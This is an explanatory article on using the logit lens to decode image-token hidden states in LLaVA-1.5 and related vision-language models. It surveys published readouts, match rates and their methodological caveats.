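# Reading image tokens with the logit lens in LLaVA-style vision-language models

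## How a LLaVA-style model takes in an image, and how the logit lens reads it

A vision-language model takes an image and some text as input and writes text in reply. Many such models join an existing image encoder to an existing language model through a small connecting network. Liu, Li and colleagues introduced LLaVA (Large Language and Vision Assistant), an early open model of this kind, in *Visual Instruction Tuning* in April 2023. The improved LLaVA-1.5 followed in October, and much of the later research into how these models work internally uses it as the test case.

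The language model receives an image only as a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers) in positions where words would otherwise go. People can't read these vectors directly, but the logit lens gives a rough translation by multiplying a vector from an intermediate layer by the matrix the model uses to choose its next word, then checking which words score highest. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, and Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, independently tried this on the image positions of LLaVA-1.5. Both groups found words for what the picture showed, at or near the matching positions in the image. Different experiments are needed to test whether the model's answers depend on what the lens picks up.

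### From a photograph to 576 image tokens

LLaVA-1.5 needs a square image of 336 by 336 pixels. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models* (Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig, 2026) describes padding the photograph to a square and then resizing it, whereas Neo and colleagues describe cropping it first. Tracing a token back to a spot in the original photograph requires knowing which method was used, since padding adds blank strips and cropping discards the margins.

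The vision encoder then cuts the square into a 24 by 24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels. The encoder is CLIP ViT-L/14, a transformer whose developers trained it to give an image and its caption similar vectors. It has 24 layers, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026), and in each layer information can pass between any two patches. The encoder's output vector for one patch may therefore hold information from anywhere in the picture.

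CLIP also computes a 577th vector, the class token, which represents the whole image. LLaVA-style code normally drops this token, leaving one vector per patch. MindNLP's *llava next*, the documentation for the successor model LLaVA-NeXT, lists dropping it as the default setting.

Each of these vectors has 1,024 numbers, but the language model needs more, so the adapter converts each vector to the right width, which is 5,120 numbers in the configuration that *X-LLaVA* (2024) gives. In the first LLaVA, the adapter was a single matrix. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, replaced it with a two-layer network for LLaVA-1.5, and the score on MME, a benchmark of yes/no questions about images, rose modestly from 1,323.8 to 1,355.2. The adapter processes each vector separately, so it cannot move information between patches. Its output for one patch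 is one *image token* (some papers say "visual token").

The image resolution determines the number of tokens. Liu and colleagues ran their earlier configurations at 224 by 224 pixels, which gives a 16 by 16 grid, or 256 tokens, with patches of the same size. Increasing the resolution to 336 by 336 pixels more than doubled that number.

The language model receives the tokens as a single row, starting at the top left corner of the image and going along each line of patches in turn. If rows, columns and tokens all count from zero, then

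index = 24 × row + column.

Suppose the dog fills a block of four by four patches, in rows 10 to 13 and columns 6 to 9. In the resized image, that is a square of 56 by 56 pixels, just under 3% of the area. Its sixteen tokens have the indices 246–249, 270–273, 294–297 and 318–321, so the block is split into four short runs in the sequence, with twenty unrelated tokens between consecutive runs. These sixteen are the dog's *object tokens*, the image tokens whose patches overlap the object. Real outlines seldom follow the patch borders, so researchers need a rule for patches that the object only partly covers. Schaumlöffel and colleagues count a token if the object's mask covers at least one pixel of its patch.

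Newer designs make it harder to match tokens to parts of the image. InternVL-3.5, which Schaumlöffel and colleagues study alongside LLaVA-1.5, merges each two-by-two block of encoder vectors into one token. It also cuts larger images into tiles and adds a reduced copy of the whole picture, so a single object can appear in two sets of tokens. LLaVA-1.5 suits this kind of research in large part because each encoder vector becomes exactly one token.

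### Hidden states and the causal mask

The 576 image tokens then enter the *language backbone*. In LLaVA-1.5 this is Vicuna, a 7- or 13-billion-parameter chat model built on LLaMA. According to Neo and colleagues, Vicuna accounts for more than 95% of the parameters in the smaller LLaVA-1.5. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes the image tokens as a prefix to the question. A fixed system message usually comes before them, so code that looks for image token 246 has to add the length of that message.

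Vicuna-7B has 32 layers. After each layer every position holds a vector, its *hidden state*. Write h(i, l) for the hidden state at position i after layer l. Then

h(i, l) = h(i, l − 1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l),

where a is what the attention step contributes, by reading other positions, and f is what the feed-forward step contributes, by transforming the position's own content. Each layer adds to the vector and does not replace it. Layer 0 is the input itself, which at an image position means the adapter's output. Counting that one, a 32-layer model has 33 states to read at each position, and this is presumably why Neo and colleagues give their layer numbers "out of 33 layers". Others count from 1 to 32 and leave the input out, so a layer number from one paper may be off by one in another.

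In the backbone, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. A *causal mask* enforces this by adding minus infinity to the attention scores for later positions, which the softmax turns into weights of zero. Image token 0, at the top left, therefore can't attend to any other image token, while token 575, at the bottom right, can attend to all of them. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because CLIP has no such mask and may already have mixed information from the whole image into token 0.

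### The lens, with a small example

To predict the first word of its answer, the model takes the hidden state from the last layer at the *last token position* of the prompt, normalises it, and multiplies it by the *unembedding matrix* W. W has one row for each entry in the vocabulary, about 32,000 in Vicuna, so the product contains one score per entry, called its *logit*. The entry with the highest logit is the model's top prediction.

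The logit lens performs the same calculation somewhere else:

logits(i, l) = W · Norm(h(i, l)),

for any position i and any layer l. It requires no training and no new parameters. The technique dates from 2020, when the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist applied it to GPT-2, a text-only model, and found that by the middle layers it usually gave a sensible guess at the next word, which later layers then refined. Other lenses put a different decoder in place of W.

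Norm is the final normalisation, which in LLaMA-type models divides the vector by its root mean square and then multiplies each number by a learned weight. Papers often leave this step out of the written formula. Jiang and colleagues, for example, write the lens as W times the hidden state.

Consider a toy model whose hidden states have three numbers and whose vocabulary has four words. The hidden state at one image position is (7, 5, 1). Its squared entries average 25, so the root mean square is 5. If the learned normalisation weights are all 1, dividing by 5 gives the normalised vector (1.4, 1.0, 0.2). Each word's logit is the dot product of this vector with the word's row in W. The row for "dog" is (2, 1, 0), so its logit is 2 × 1.4 + 1 × 1.0 + 0 × 0.2 = 3.8. Softmax converts the four logits to probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by the sum of all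 four.

| Word | Row of W | Logit | Probability | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (2, 1, 0) | 3.8 | 0.64 | 1 |
| cat | (1, 1, 2) | 2.8 | 0.24 | 2 |
| grass | (0, 1, 4) | 1.8 | 0.09 | 3 |
| the | (−1, 2, 1) | 0.8 | 0.03 | 4 |

This list of words with their scores or ranks is the *readout* for one position and one layer. A word's rank is one plus the number of vocabulary entries with a higher logit.

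Without the normalisation, the logits would be five times as large (19, 14, 9 and 4). The ranks would stay the same, but the probability of "dog" would rise from 0.64 to 0.99. Dividing a vector by a single number never changes the order of the words (the learned weights can, when they differ), but it has a large effect on the probabilities. This matters for image tokens because their norms (the lengths of their vectors) are typically much higher than those of text tokens, as Neo and colleagues note.

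### Why rank and probability can disagree

With 32,000 entries in place of four, rank and probability can disagree even when everyone normalises in the same way. A word at rank 50 is in the top 0.2% of the vocabulary, but its probability may be close to zero if a few higher-ranked words have nearly all of the probability. In a flat distribution, even the top word may have a probability of 1% or less. For a patch on a yellow car, most of the probability might go to "car" and "vehicle", leaving almost none for "yellow", even though it ranks thousands of places above "red" and "blue". Comparing the ranks of colour words would then clearly show the colour, while the probability of "yellow" would suggest it was missing.

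Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, compared both kinds of score on LLaVA-1.6-7B, a successor to LLaVA-1.5 with a different language backbone. They first tested how well each score separated colours that annotators had marked as present on an object from colours marked as absent. The rank score reached a ROC-AUC of 0.97 and the probability score 0.79, where ROC-AUC is the chance that a true case scores higher than a false one (0.5 is guessing). For separating the object's own region from the rest of the image, the figures were 0.90 and 0.53. These gaps are not due to ranks alone, because the rank method also compares each word with its competitors and passes the scores from every layer to a small classifier, while the probability method keeps only the highest value from any layer. Still, a near-zero probability is poor evidence that a token carries no information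 about a concept.

Both measures apply to vocabulary entries, which are often fragments of words. The lens may return "diam" where a person would say "diamond". Neo and colleagues make an educated guess at the full word when they label their pictures, which is enough for illustration. Counting requires a rule, and Jiang and colleagues take the highest probability among a word's pieces. This rule is lenient, since "hot dog" would score highly on any patch that decodes to "dog", and a short fragment that begins a dozen different words counts for all of them. Capital letters and spaces cause a smaller problem, since the vocabulary may hold "yellow" and "Yellow", each with and without a leading space, as separate entries. Veikherman and colleagues collect the four variants and keep the best rank.

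### Image tokens ahead of the question cannot reflect it

When the image tokens come before the question, the causal mask prevents the hidden states at image positions, in every layer, from depending on what the user asks. Veikherman and colleagues state that the rankings depend only on the image in the models they test. All 576 readouts are the same whether the user asks "What animal is this?" or "What colour is the grass?", so a researcher can compute them once per image and use them for every question.

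This also limits what a readout can explain. If the model answers one question about the dog correctly and another wrongly, the states at the dog's positions are identical both times. The difference has to arise at the later positions of the question and the answer, in what information the model takes from the image there and how it uses that information.

If the question comes before the image, every image position can attend to the question's text. When the prompt asks "Is there a dog in this picture?" before showing the image, a "dog" in the readout may therefore come from the question rather than the pixels. The first LLaVA was trained on both orders, because Liu and colleagues chose at random whether the image or the question came first in the opening turn of a conversation. In their published logit lens work on LLaVA-1.5, Neo and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues place the image first,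 so the question cannot influence their readouts at image positions.

### Why readable words came as a surprise

Why the lens works on a text-only model can be explained fairly simply. In pretraining, the model has to predict the next token at every position, so the final vector at each position must be one that W can turn into a word. Each layer only adds to the vector, so the vectors a few layers earlier are likely to point in roughly the same direction.

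In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu and colleagues compute LLaVA's training loss only on the assistant's answers and the markers that end them. Image positions affect this loss indirectly, through later positions that attend to them, so training does not directly reward the vector at a patch for resembling the word "dog". No other position attends to the image positions after the last layer, so training places no requirement on their final state. Jiang and colleagues make the same general point, that nobody directly trained the model to move its image representations closer to the words for the objects they depict.

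The adapter's output usually doesn't resemble words. Liu and colleagues train LLaVA in two stages. In the first, they freeze the vision encoder and the language model and train only the adapter, using image-caption pairs (558,000 for LLaVA-1.5). In the second, they also train the language model, using 665,000 examples for LLaVA-1.5. The stated aim of the first stage is to align image features with the language model's word embeddings, and Liu and colleagues compare the result to a visual tokenizer. But a vector can make the right caption likely without being close to the embedding of any word in it. Drawing on earlier work, Neo and colleagues describe the adapter's output as *soft prompts*, which steer a language model but mean nothing when decoded into vocabulary words. That description may be slightly too strong for some models. In LLaVA-1.6, Veikherman and colleagues show patches on a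 hat and a bowl that decode to those words from the earliest layers on. For most patches, though, readable words appear only in later layers.

Somewhere between the input and the late layers, the backbone turns unreadable image vectors into readable ones, without any instruction to do so. This may be because Vicuna's layers were pretrained to turn vectors into next-word predictions, and the comparatively brief fine-tuning on images left most of that behaviour in place. Image vectors passing through these layers would then also be pushed towards the vocabulary. Similarly, Neo and colleagues suggest that a known hypothesis about text models, that they build predictions by promoting concepts in vocabulary space, may extend to vision-language models. This seems plausible, but next-word training alone does not obviously explain why the lens often shows a name for what is in an image patch, when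 on text it mostly shows a guess at the next word.

### Two hypotheses about where an object's information sits

Reading "dog" at the dog's patches is only informative if the model keeps information about the dog at those positions. In 2024 there were good reasons both to believe and to doubt this, and Neo and colleagues presented the two views as competing hypotheses.

One possibility is that information about an object stays at the object's own positions. A 2024 finding by Sonia Joseph and Neel Nanda supports this. In the late layers of ordinary vision transformers, the tokens at an object's location tend to align with the vector for that object's class, again without being trained to do so. However, their models, unlike CLIP, were trained to classify ImageNet images. LLaVA-1.5's training data gives some further reason to expect location information to survive. According to Liu and colleagues'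 breakdown, about a fifth of the 665,000 examples ask for a description of a particular region or for a region's coordinates, which would be hard to produce without information about where things are in the image.

The rival hypothesis is that the model relies on a few tokens that summarise the whole image. Darcet and colleagues (2024) found that vision transformers, including a variant of CLIP, produce some tokens with unusually large norms. These tokens, which Neo and colleagues call *register tokens*, tend to sit on background patches and appear to carry global information about the image instead of local detail. CLIP's training makes the hypothesis credible because it matches whole images with whole captions and doesn't require the encoder to keep a patch's content in place. Since every patch can attend to every other, the encoder could store information about the dog in the token for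 a patch of lawn.

Neo and colleagues identify register tokens in LLaVA-1.5 as image tokens whose norm is more than two standard deviations from the average, which selects about three of the 576 tokens in each image. Schaumlöffel and colleagues use the same cut-off but select only tokens above the average. Neo and colleagues measure the norm after the adapter, whereas Darcet and colleagues found register tokens inside vision transformers. The adapter is a two-layer network that can change the norms, so the two methods may select slightly different tokens.

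The hypotheses lead to opposite predictions about removing tokens. If the three register tokens hold the information the model uses to name the dog, removing them should make the model much worse at naming it, and removing the dog's own sixteen tokens should hardly matter. Neo and colleagues tried both kinds of removal and found roughly the reverse.

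## What the decoded words look like in individual images

If information about an object stays at the object's own positions, the logit lens should return different words for different parts of the same image. In the published examples, it often does. Three groups have shown patch-by-patch readouts, but they used different models and chose their patches in different ways, which affects how far each example can be trusted.

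### Four pictures in LLaVA-1.5

Neo and colleagues show four images with decoded words written over the patches they came from. The words come from a range of middle and late layers, and a single image can include words from several of them.

In one image, patches on the same sweater decode to different words. Some decode to "swe", presumably the first piece of "sweater", and others to "diam" and "cross", which fit the pattern on the fabric.

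In a picture of a child in a go-kart, patches on the child's face decode to "look" and "gaz" (which Neo and colleagues complete to "gaze"). These words describe what the child is doing, whereas someone listing the objects in the picture would have written "face".

In the picture of a switch, some patches decode to the Chinese and Korean words for "year" and "month". Neo and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, because Chris Wendler and colleagues had reported in 2024 that the middle layers of Llama models tend to decode to English even when the text is in another language. One possible explanation, which Neo and colleagues don't test, is that Chinese and Korean dates put the word for "year" directly after the number (2024年). If the patches show digits, the lens may be showing the model's prediction of the next character rather than a translation of something in the picture.

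The last picture shows a bunch of apples. Number words appear on it, but they sit on background patches and not on the fruit.

### Three objects followed through the layers of LLaVA-1.6

Veikherman and colleagues used photographs from Visual Attributes in the Wild, a dataset that lists properties such as colour and material for each marked object. For a plate, a hat and a bowl, they randomly chose five image tokens inside the object's bounding box and printed each token's top-ranked word at every layer. The results show the layer at which a word first appears and whether it remains in later layers.

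The plate's tokens are uninformative in the early layers, but from the middle layers onward they decode to "plate", "white" and "round". The hat's and bowl's tokens decode to the objects' names from the earliest layers, and later also to "red" for the hat and "glass" for the bowl. Someone who looked only at an early layer would conclude that the model had recognised the hat but missed the plate.

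Drawing the tokens at random prevents the researchers from showing only the best patches of an object, though the three objects may still be favourable examples. A bounding box also includes some background. For a circular plate seen from directly above, about 21% of a tight bounding box lies outside the plate (1 − π/4), so on average about one of five random tokens would show the table.

### Seven types of readout

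Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) add examples in *LatentLens*. They built most of the models themselves by training an adapter between a frozen vision encoder and a frozen language model. They compare the logit lens with their own method, also called LatentLens, which describes a hidden state by finding similar hidden states from a large store of captions. Their examples include many nonsensical readouts, which are rare in the other two sets. Together, the three sets contain at least seven types of readout.

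| Type | Example | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Class name | "plate", "hat" and "bowl" on those objects (LLaVA-1.6) | It names the object that the patch overlaps |
| Part or attribute | "white" on the plate (LLaVA-1.6), "cross" on the sweater (LLaVA-1.5) | It is true of the object or of that spot, but would fit many other objects |
| Word fragment | "swe", "diam", "gaz" (LLaVA-1.5) | It needs more letters to make sense, and several endings are possible |
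| Word in another language | "year" and "month" in Chinese and Korean on the switch (LLaVA-1.5) | Its translation fits one of the other types |
| Likely next word | "so potato" on the printed word "couch" (OLMo with CLIP) | It would follow a name for the patch, but doesn't describe the patch |
| Whole-image fact | Number words behind the apples (LLaVA-1.5) | It may be true of the picture, but nothing in the patch shows it |
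| Noise | "CascadeType" (Qwen2 with DINOv2) | It fits neither the patch nor the picture |

These types can overlap. "Swe" is both a fragment and, if the guess is right, a class name. Krojer and colleagues grade readouts more coarsely, as *concrete* (something visible in the marked region), *abstract* (a related idea, such as an emotion or an activity), or *global* (something visible elsewhere in the image). "Gaze" on a face would probably count as abstract.

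The "couch" example comes from a picture with words printed in it. The model joins OLMo-7B, an open language model, to the same CLIP encoder that LLaVA-1.5 uses. On the patch where LatentLens returns "couch", the logit lens returns "so potato", presumably because "couch potato" is a common phrase. Elsewhere it returns "Tomato", which Krojer and colleagues describe as a correct next-word prediction on the printed text. The backbone seems to process an image of a word much like the word itself, so the lens shows what might come next, as it does on ordinary text. A reader who only checks whether the decoded word occurs somewhere in the picture can be misled, because "Tomato" would pass that check while describing the wrong patch.

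Word order helps with less obvious cases. In English, a colour or material usually comes before the noun, so "red" after "hat" or "glass" after "bowl" is more plausible as a description than as a predicted next word. The reverse order is harder to interpret, because "bowl" after "glass" could name the object or continue the phrase.

Some attributes cannot be seen in a single patch. Veikherman and colleagues point out that a small area near the middle of a red wooden table is enough to identify its colour and material, but judging its shape requires seeing the outer edge. When a token from the middle of a plate decodes to "round", the information must come from somewhere else. CLIP may have mixed in the plate's outline from other patches, or the language backbone may associate plates with roundness. A square plate would separate the two explanations, because if a token from its middle still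 decoded to "round", the word would come from the association and not from the plate's outline.

Word fragments require the most interpretation. "Diam" could begin "diameter" or "diamond", "gaz" could begin "gazebo", and "swe" could begin "Sweden". Readers choose a completion by looking at the image, which is the same image the readout is supposed to describe. They might also mistake a fragment for a whole word. Krojer and colleagues give the example of "belfry", which consists of the pieces "b", "elf" and "ry". If a lens returned only the middle piece, it would look like the word "elf". With LatentLens, readers don't have to guess the rest of the word, because each reference state comes from a known sentence that includes the neighbouring pieces.

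Noise is harder to spot when it is an ordinary word than when it is a string like "CascadeType", a name from computer code. On one patch, the logit lens returned "minority", "mostly" and "oya", while LatentLens returned captions about balding and older men. A reader looking for a link could connect "minority" to a person. It helps to check whether the same word, or a related one, persists over several layers and on neighbouring patches of the same object. The plate's readouts do persist over layers, since "plate" and its attributes appear from the middle layers onward. Agreement between methods is weaker evidence. On another patch, both the logit lens and a comparison with the model's input embeddings returned forms of "gold", but both methods draw on the same vocabulary and could share a bias.

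### How much selection could explain

LLaVA-1.5 has 576 image positions with 33 readable states each, so one image yields 19,008 top-ranked words. If a meaningless readout had a one in a thousand chance of fitting something in the picture, about nineteen words would fit by luck, which is enough to fill a figure. The real number would depend on how often neighbouring positions and layers share the same word, but a few well-placed labels are still weak evidence about the rest of the image.

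The sweater result is still unlikely to be luck, because "swe", "diam" and "cross" all fit the sweater, and "diam" and "cross" also fit its pattern. This one case is enough to show that the lens can return a specific, correct description of part of an image. The full set of examples shows what forms these descriptions take.

The hand-labelled pictures don't show how often image tokens decode to a fitting word, because Neo and colleagues chose which images to show, which positions to label and which layer to take each label from. They also published an interactive demo where readers can look at more images and at patches beyond the labelled ones. In their systematic count, the correct class word ranked first for fewer than a quarter of the object tokens, even in the best layer for each image.

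The closest thing to an unselected sample comes from Krojer and colleagues, who drew twenty image tokens at random, four from each of five layers, across ten models. Most of the logit lens readouts are noise. For example, one token at the input layer gives "cir", "faucet" and "rawn", and another at layer 24 gives "classpath" along with characters that don't display.

This sample can't be applied directly to LLaVA-1.5, which is not among the ten models. Nine of the ten have language models that stayed frozen, whereas LLaVA's was trained further on image conversations. Several also have much larger vocabularies than Vicuna, with many programming terms, so their noise will look different. And eight of the twenty tokens come from the input layer and layer 8, where the logit lens rarely works well. But the sample differs enough from the four labelled pictures to suggest that hand-picked examples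 make a typical readout look better than it is.

People also tend to find connections when they look for them. Krojer and colleagues noticed this in GPT-5, which graded their readouts. When they gave it whole sentences instead of single words, its reasoning more often produced associations that might not exist. A person comparing a fragment with a photograph could make a similar mistake. A fairer test would hide the picture while someone completes the fragments, or mix in readouts from other images.

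### The number words behind the apples

Neo and colleagues followed up only one case study, the number words, with an intervention. They ablated the background tokens that decoded to numbers, but the model's description of the image did not change, and the numbers still appeared in the readout. They report this in one sentence and don't say how many images they tested.

"Ablating" here presumably means the mean ablation used elsewhere in the paper, which replaces the adapter's output at each chosen position with an average image token, calculated from 50,000 ImageNet images. This happens before the first layer of the backbone, so it removes whatever the vision encoder had stored about this particular picture at those positions. The backbone can still write new information there in later layers.

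The numbers remained in the background tokens after the ablation, so the backbone must be able to produce them by itself. If the encoder had stored the count for the whole scene in those tokens, which would support the register-token hypothesis, the ablation should have deleted it. Neo and colleagues therefore suspect that the numbers are a by-product of language processing and not information that those image tokens carried from the encoder.

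The backbone could produce these number words in at least two ways. Its attention steps could collect information from earlier image tokens, including those on the apples, and write a count at a later position, in which case the number would depend on the picture. Alternatively, the backbone might tend to produce number words at featureless positions whatever the image shows, which would make the numbers meaningless. Showing the model pictures with two, five and nine apples would help distinguish these explanations, because a real count should change with the number of apples. Neo and colleagues don't report such a test, and they say only that the numbers "possibly" refer to object counts.

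The unchanged description shows that the model could produce it without the information the encoder had supplied at those background patches. The model may still use the numbers, because the ablation didn't remove them and later positions could have read them. Testing whether it does would require preventing later positions from attending to the background tokens, or changing those tokens' hidden states in the layers where the numbers appear. It would also require asking the model how many apples there are, since a general description may never mention a number.

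Neo and colleagues suggest that artefacts of this kind might help explain why vision-language models built on CLIP often classify images less accurately than CLIP does alone, but they don't test this.

The same uncertainty applies to readouts that look sensible. A peer reviewer asked Krojer and colleagues how they knew that LatentLens descriptions reflected something that influenced the model's behaviour rather than a side effect. They replied in an appendix, "we don't". They had tried setting about 30% of the image tokens to zero, either readable or unreadable ones, to see which removal damaged the model's captions more. Some of the language models behaved strangely when this was done, and the researchers considered the results too preliminary to share.

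## How often, and in which layers, patches decode to the right word

Neo and colleagues also measured how often the logit lens works. They used 170 images from the validation set of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which annotators have outlined the objects and assigned each to one of 80 classes. Each image had an object of 20,000 to 30,000 square pixels. In every layer, they decoded the object's tokens to their top-ranked words and checked for the correct class word, such as "dog". The *match rate* is the share of object tokens that pass this check.

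In LLaVA-1.5, the match rate in each image's best layer averaged 23.7%, and the best layer was on average layer 25.7 out of 33. In Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model from Alibaba's Qwen series, the match rate averaged 6.5% across 253 images, and the best layer was on average layer 25.1 out of 29.

Neo and colleagues describe the objects as roughly half the image's width and a third of its height. An object that size would cover a sixth of the image, or 96 of the 576 tokens, of which about 23 would decode to the class word. Judging by the pixel counts, the objects seem somewhat smaller, since 25,000 square pixels is only 8% of a typical 640 by 480 COCO photograph.

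If tokens decoded to random entries in Vicuna's vocabulary, about one in 32,000 would match, so 23.7% is far above chance. A better comparison would be how often tokens outside the object decode to the same word, which Neo and colleagues don't report. If a fifth of the lawn tokens around a dog also decoded to "dog", the match rate would be weak evidence that the word is specific to the dog's patches.

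### Choosing the best layer for each image raises the rate

Neo and colleagues picked the layer with the highest match rate separately for each image, after seeing the results for every layer. An invented example with three images and three layers shows what this does:

| Image | Layer 22 | Layer 25 | Layer 28 | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 40% | 20% | 10% | 40% |
| Bus | 10% | 30% | 20% | 30% |
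| Chair | 0% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Average | 17% | 20% | 17% | 30% |

The best single layer for all three images is layer 25, which gives 20%. Choosing the best layer separately for each image gives 30% from the same readouts.

Some of that gain may be real, because images may become readable at different depths. The rest is luck, since the highest of 33 noisy match rates tends to exceed even the highest true rate. The effect of luck is probably limited, because each layer only adds to the vector it receives, so neighbouring layers give similar readouts. A researcher could remove this effect by choosing the layer on half of the images and measuring the match rate on the other half.

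In the example, the best layers are 22, 25 and 28, which average 25, but only the bus peaks at layer 25. Similarly, the average best layer of 25.7 could come from most images peaking near layer 26 or from peaks spread widely across layers.

### Requiring the exact class word lowers it

Suppose ten tokens cover a dog and decode to "dog", "dog", "pu", "ter", the Chinese word for dog, "fur", "ear", "tail", "in" and a comma. Two are the exact class word, so the match rate is 20%. Counting "pu" as "puppy", "ter" as "terrier" and the Chinese word as a translation raises it to 50%. Also counting the dog's fur and body parts raises it to 80%. Only "in" and the comma are uninformative. In *Reading Images Like Texts*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) often found "in" on image tokens in LLaVA-1.5.

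COCO's classes are also coarse. They include "person" but not "sweater" or "face", so a token on a sweater that decodes to "swe" would count as a failure, even though "swe" describes the patch better than "person" does. Several of the most striking readouts in Neo and colleagues' pictures would have lowered the match rate for the same reason.

Class names that are split into several tokens are another problem, and Neo and colleagues don't say how they scored them when they describe the count. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (Feucht, Krojer and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem in a later test by keeping only classes whose names are single tokens, which in Qwen3's vocabulary is 56 of the 80. Vicuna's vocabulary is about a fifth the size of Qwen2.5's, so it probably splits more of the names.

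Exact matching in English may penalise Qwen models more heavily. Li and colleagues found readouts in both English and Chinese in Qwen2.5-VL, and Feucht and colleagues report that readouts from Qwen3-VL are often Chinese. If Qwen2-VL behaves the same way, the language of the readout explains some of the gap between 23.7% and 6.5%. The 6.5% may also be a share of all image tokens rather than object tokens, because Neo and colleagues refer to object tokens for LLaVA-1.5 but "visual tokens" for Qwen2-VL. They say they followed the same method, so this is probably just loose wording. But if they did mean all the image tokens, and the object covered a sixth of the image, 6.5% of the whole could be as much as 39% of the object. The two figures are therefore poor evidence that Qwen2-VL's image tokens are less informative.

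### Large objects may be easier

The match rate covers only large objects. Neo and colleagues chose objects less than a tenth that size, 1,000 to 2,000 square pixels, for their token-removal experiments, and they don't report a match rate for objects that small.

Larger objects have proportionally fewer patches on their borders. If a square object is three patches wide and its edges fall inside patches, it touches 16 patches but fills only 4 of them, or 25%. An object ten patches wide touches 121 and fills 81, or 67%. Patches that also show background have more than one reasonable readout, so small objects should score lower under any rule that counts partly covered patches. But a patch of a large dog may show only fur, which could make it harder to decode as "dog" than a patch showing a whole tiny dog. The border effect seems likely to be stronger, but confirming that would require counting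 correct patches across several object sizes.

### A word can be rare on the object and still appear in most images

One matching token is enough to reveal an object, so a match rate of 23.7% doesn't mean that the lens misses three objects out of four. If each of 60 object tokens had an independent 5% chance of decoding to "dog", at least one would do so in 95% of images. Real tokens are far from independent, but the share of objects revealed can still be higher than the share of tokens that match.

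Li and colleagues tested decoded image tokens on POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether a given object is in a picture. They counted the answer as "yes" whenever any of LLaVA-1.5's image tokens decoded to the object's name or a listed synonym, ignoring the model's own answer. Accuracy, precision and recall were almost identical to those of the model's normal answers. They used POPE's random set, where the absent objects are drawn at random and are often easy to rule out. Similar scores also don't show that the two methods got the same questions right. But for deciding whether an object is present anywhere in the image, the decoded tokens seem to be about as good as the model's own answers.

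### Three other ways to follow the readouts through the layers

To choose a layer to decode from, Li and colleagues measured what they call the *emergence rate*, the share of all image tokens whose top word names any annotated object in the picture. They used 500 images from GQA, a dataset of questions about annotated photographs. The measure ignores location, so a token on the dog that decodes to "grass" counts if grass is annotated anywhere in the image. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, layer 25 of 32 stood out. They averaged over all 500 images before choosing it, which avoids the problem of picking a separate best layer for each image. The result is still close to Neo and colleagues' 25.7.

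In *Phase Diagram of Vision Large Language Models Inference*, Wei, Shi and Inoue (2024) measured recall, the share of words in a human-written caption that also appear among the decoded words. They used 400 images from COCO and 400 from Winoground, a small handmade dataset that pairs captions containing the same words in different orders. Recall rose from 0.1 to 0.39 between layers 10 and 32, then began to fall at about layer 33.

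Wei and colleagues studied both LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, another early vision-language model, and don't say which one produced this curve. It was probably InstructBLIP, because in their limitations section they describe testing one model and list LLaVA among those still to try. The first author's master's thesis, *Investigating Multimodal Interaction in Vision Large Language Models* (Wei, 2025), also supports this. It reports similar measurements for each model separately, and the recall charts for InstructBLIP go up to 0.4 on COCO and 0.5 on Winoground, while those for LLaVA-1.5 go up to 0.6. The thesis uses the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna, which has 40 layers, for both models. That fits the earlier curve too, because a decline starting at layer 33 couldn't happen in the 32-layer version.

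Unlike LLaVA, InstructBLIP has no image tokens that correspond to patches. Its adapter condenses the whole image into 32 vectors, using the user's instruction as an additional input. The recall of 0.39 is therefore a figure for whole images and can't be compared with a match rate for patches.

Wei found the same general pattern in LLaVA-1.5-13B. Precision and recall are close to zero in the lowest layers, climb from about layer 10, and fluctuate after layer 30. Precision, the share of decoded words that occur in the captions, is so low that its charts only go up to 0.08. The model's 576 image tokens give it many chances to produce each caption word, which raises recall, but even more chances to produce words that no caption contains, which lowers precision.

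Wei also varied the prompt, using a captioning instruction, a question, random vocabulary entries or no text. The LLaVA-1.5 curves nearly coincide. This is expected because the image comes first and the causal mask keeps its tokens from attending to the prompt, so the result mainly confirms that the measurement works. The curves differ in InstructBLIP, whose adapter takes the instruction as input. There, the empty prompt gives the best readouts from about layer 13 to layer 30, then falls well below the meaningful prompts.

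In *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024; a different group from the Jiang and Kachinthaya team) decoded three regions of one picture in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The words had little to do with their patches in layers 5 to 18 but fitted them in layers 19 to 26. They had already divided the layers this way by measuring how much the attention steps contributed to predicting object words in the model's own descriptions, averaged over objects from 2,000 COCO images. The readouts are consistent with that division, but one picture can't establish such a precise boundary on its own.

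### Newer models become readable late

Most of the newer measurements come from Qwen models, where the readable layers tend to be closer to the end. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Li and colleagues chose the final layer. They call it layer 32 in the main text, but their specifications list 28 layers for the language model and 32 for the vision encoder, so 32 is probably a mistake. At the final layer, the logit lens gives exactly the model's next-word prediction at each position. If the emergence rate peaks there, Qwen2.5-VL's predictions at image positions are often names of objects in the picture.

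Feucht and colleagues studied COCO objects in several newer models, including Qwen3-VL and Molmo2. For each layer, they took the highest probability of a class word at any image token, and compared images that contain the object with images that don't. With the ordinary logit lens, the two groups differed only in late layers. A word can rank high even when its probability is near zero, so a test based on rank might have found a difference in earlier layers.

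Feucht and colleagues also measured how well the readouts outline the object in Qwen3-VL. They marked each token whose highest probability in any layer exceeded a threshold set on separate images. They then divided the number of tokens in both the marked area and the true object by the number in either. The average score was 0.223 for the 2-billion-parameter model and 0.161 for the 8-billion-parameter one. If the object and the marked area each covered 50 tokens, a score of 0.22 would mean they shared about 18. They call the results quite low and suggest that register tokens may be part of the reason.

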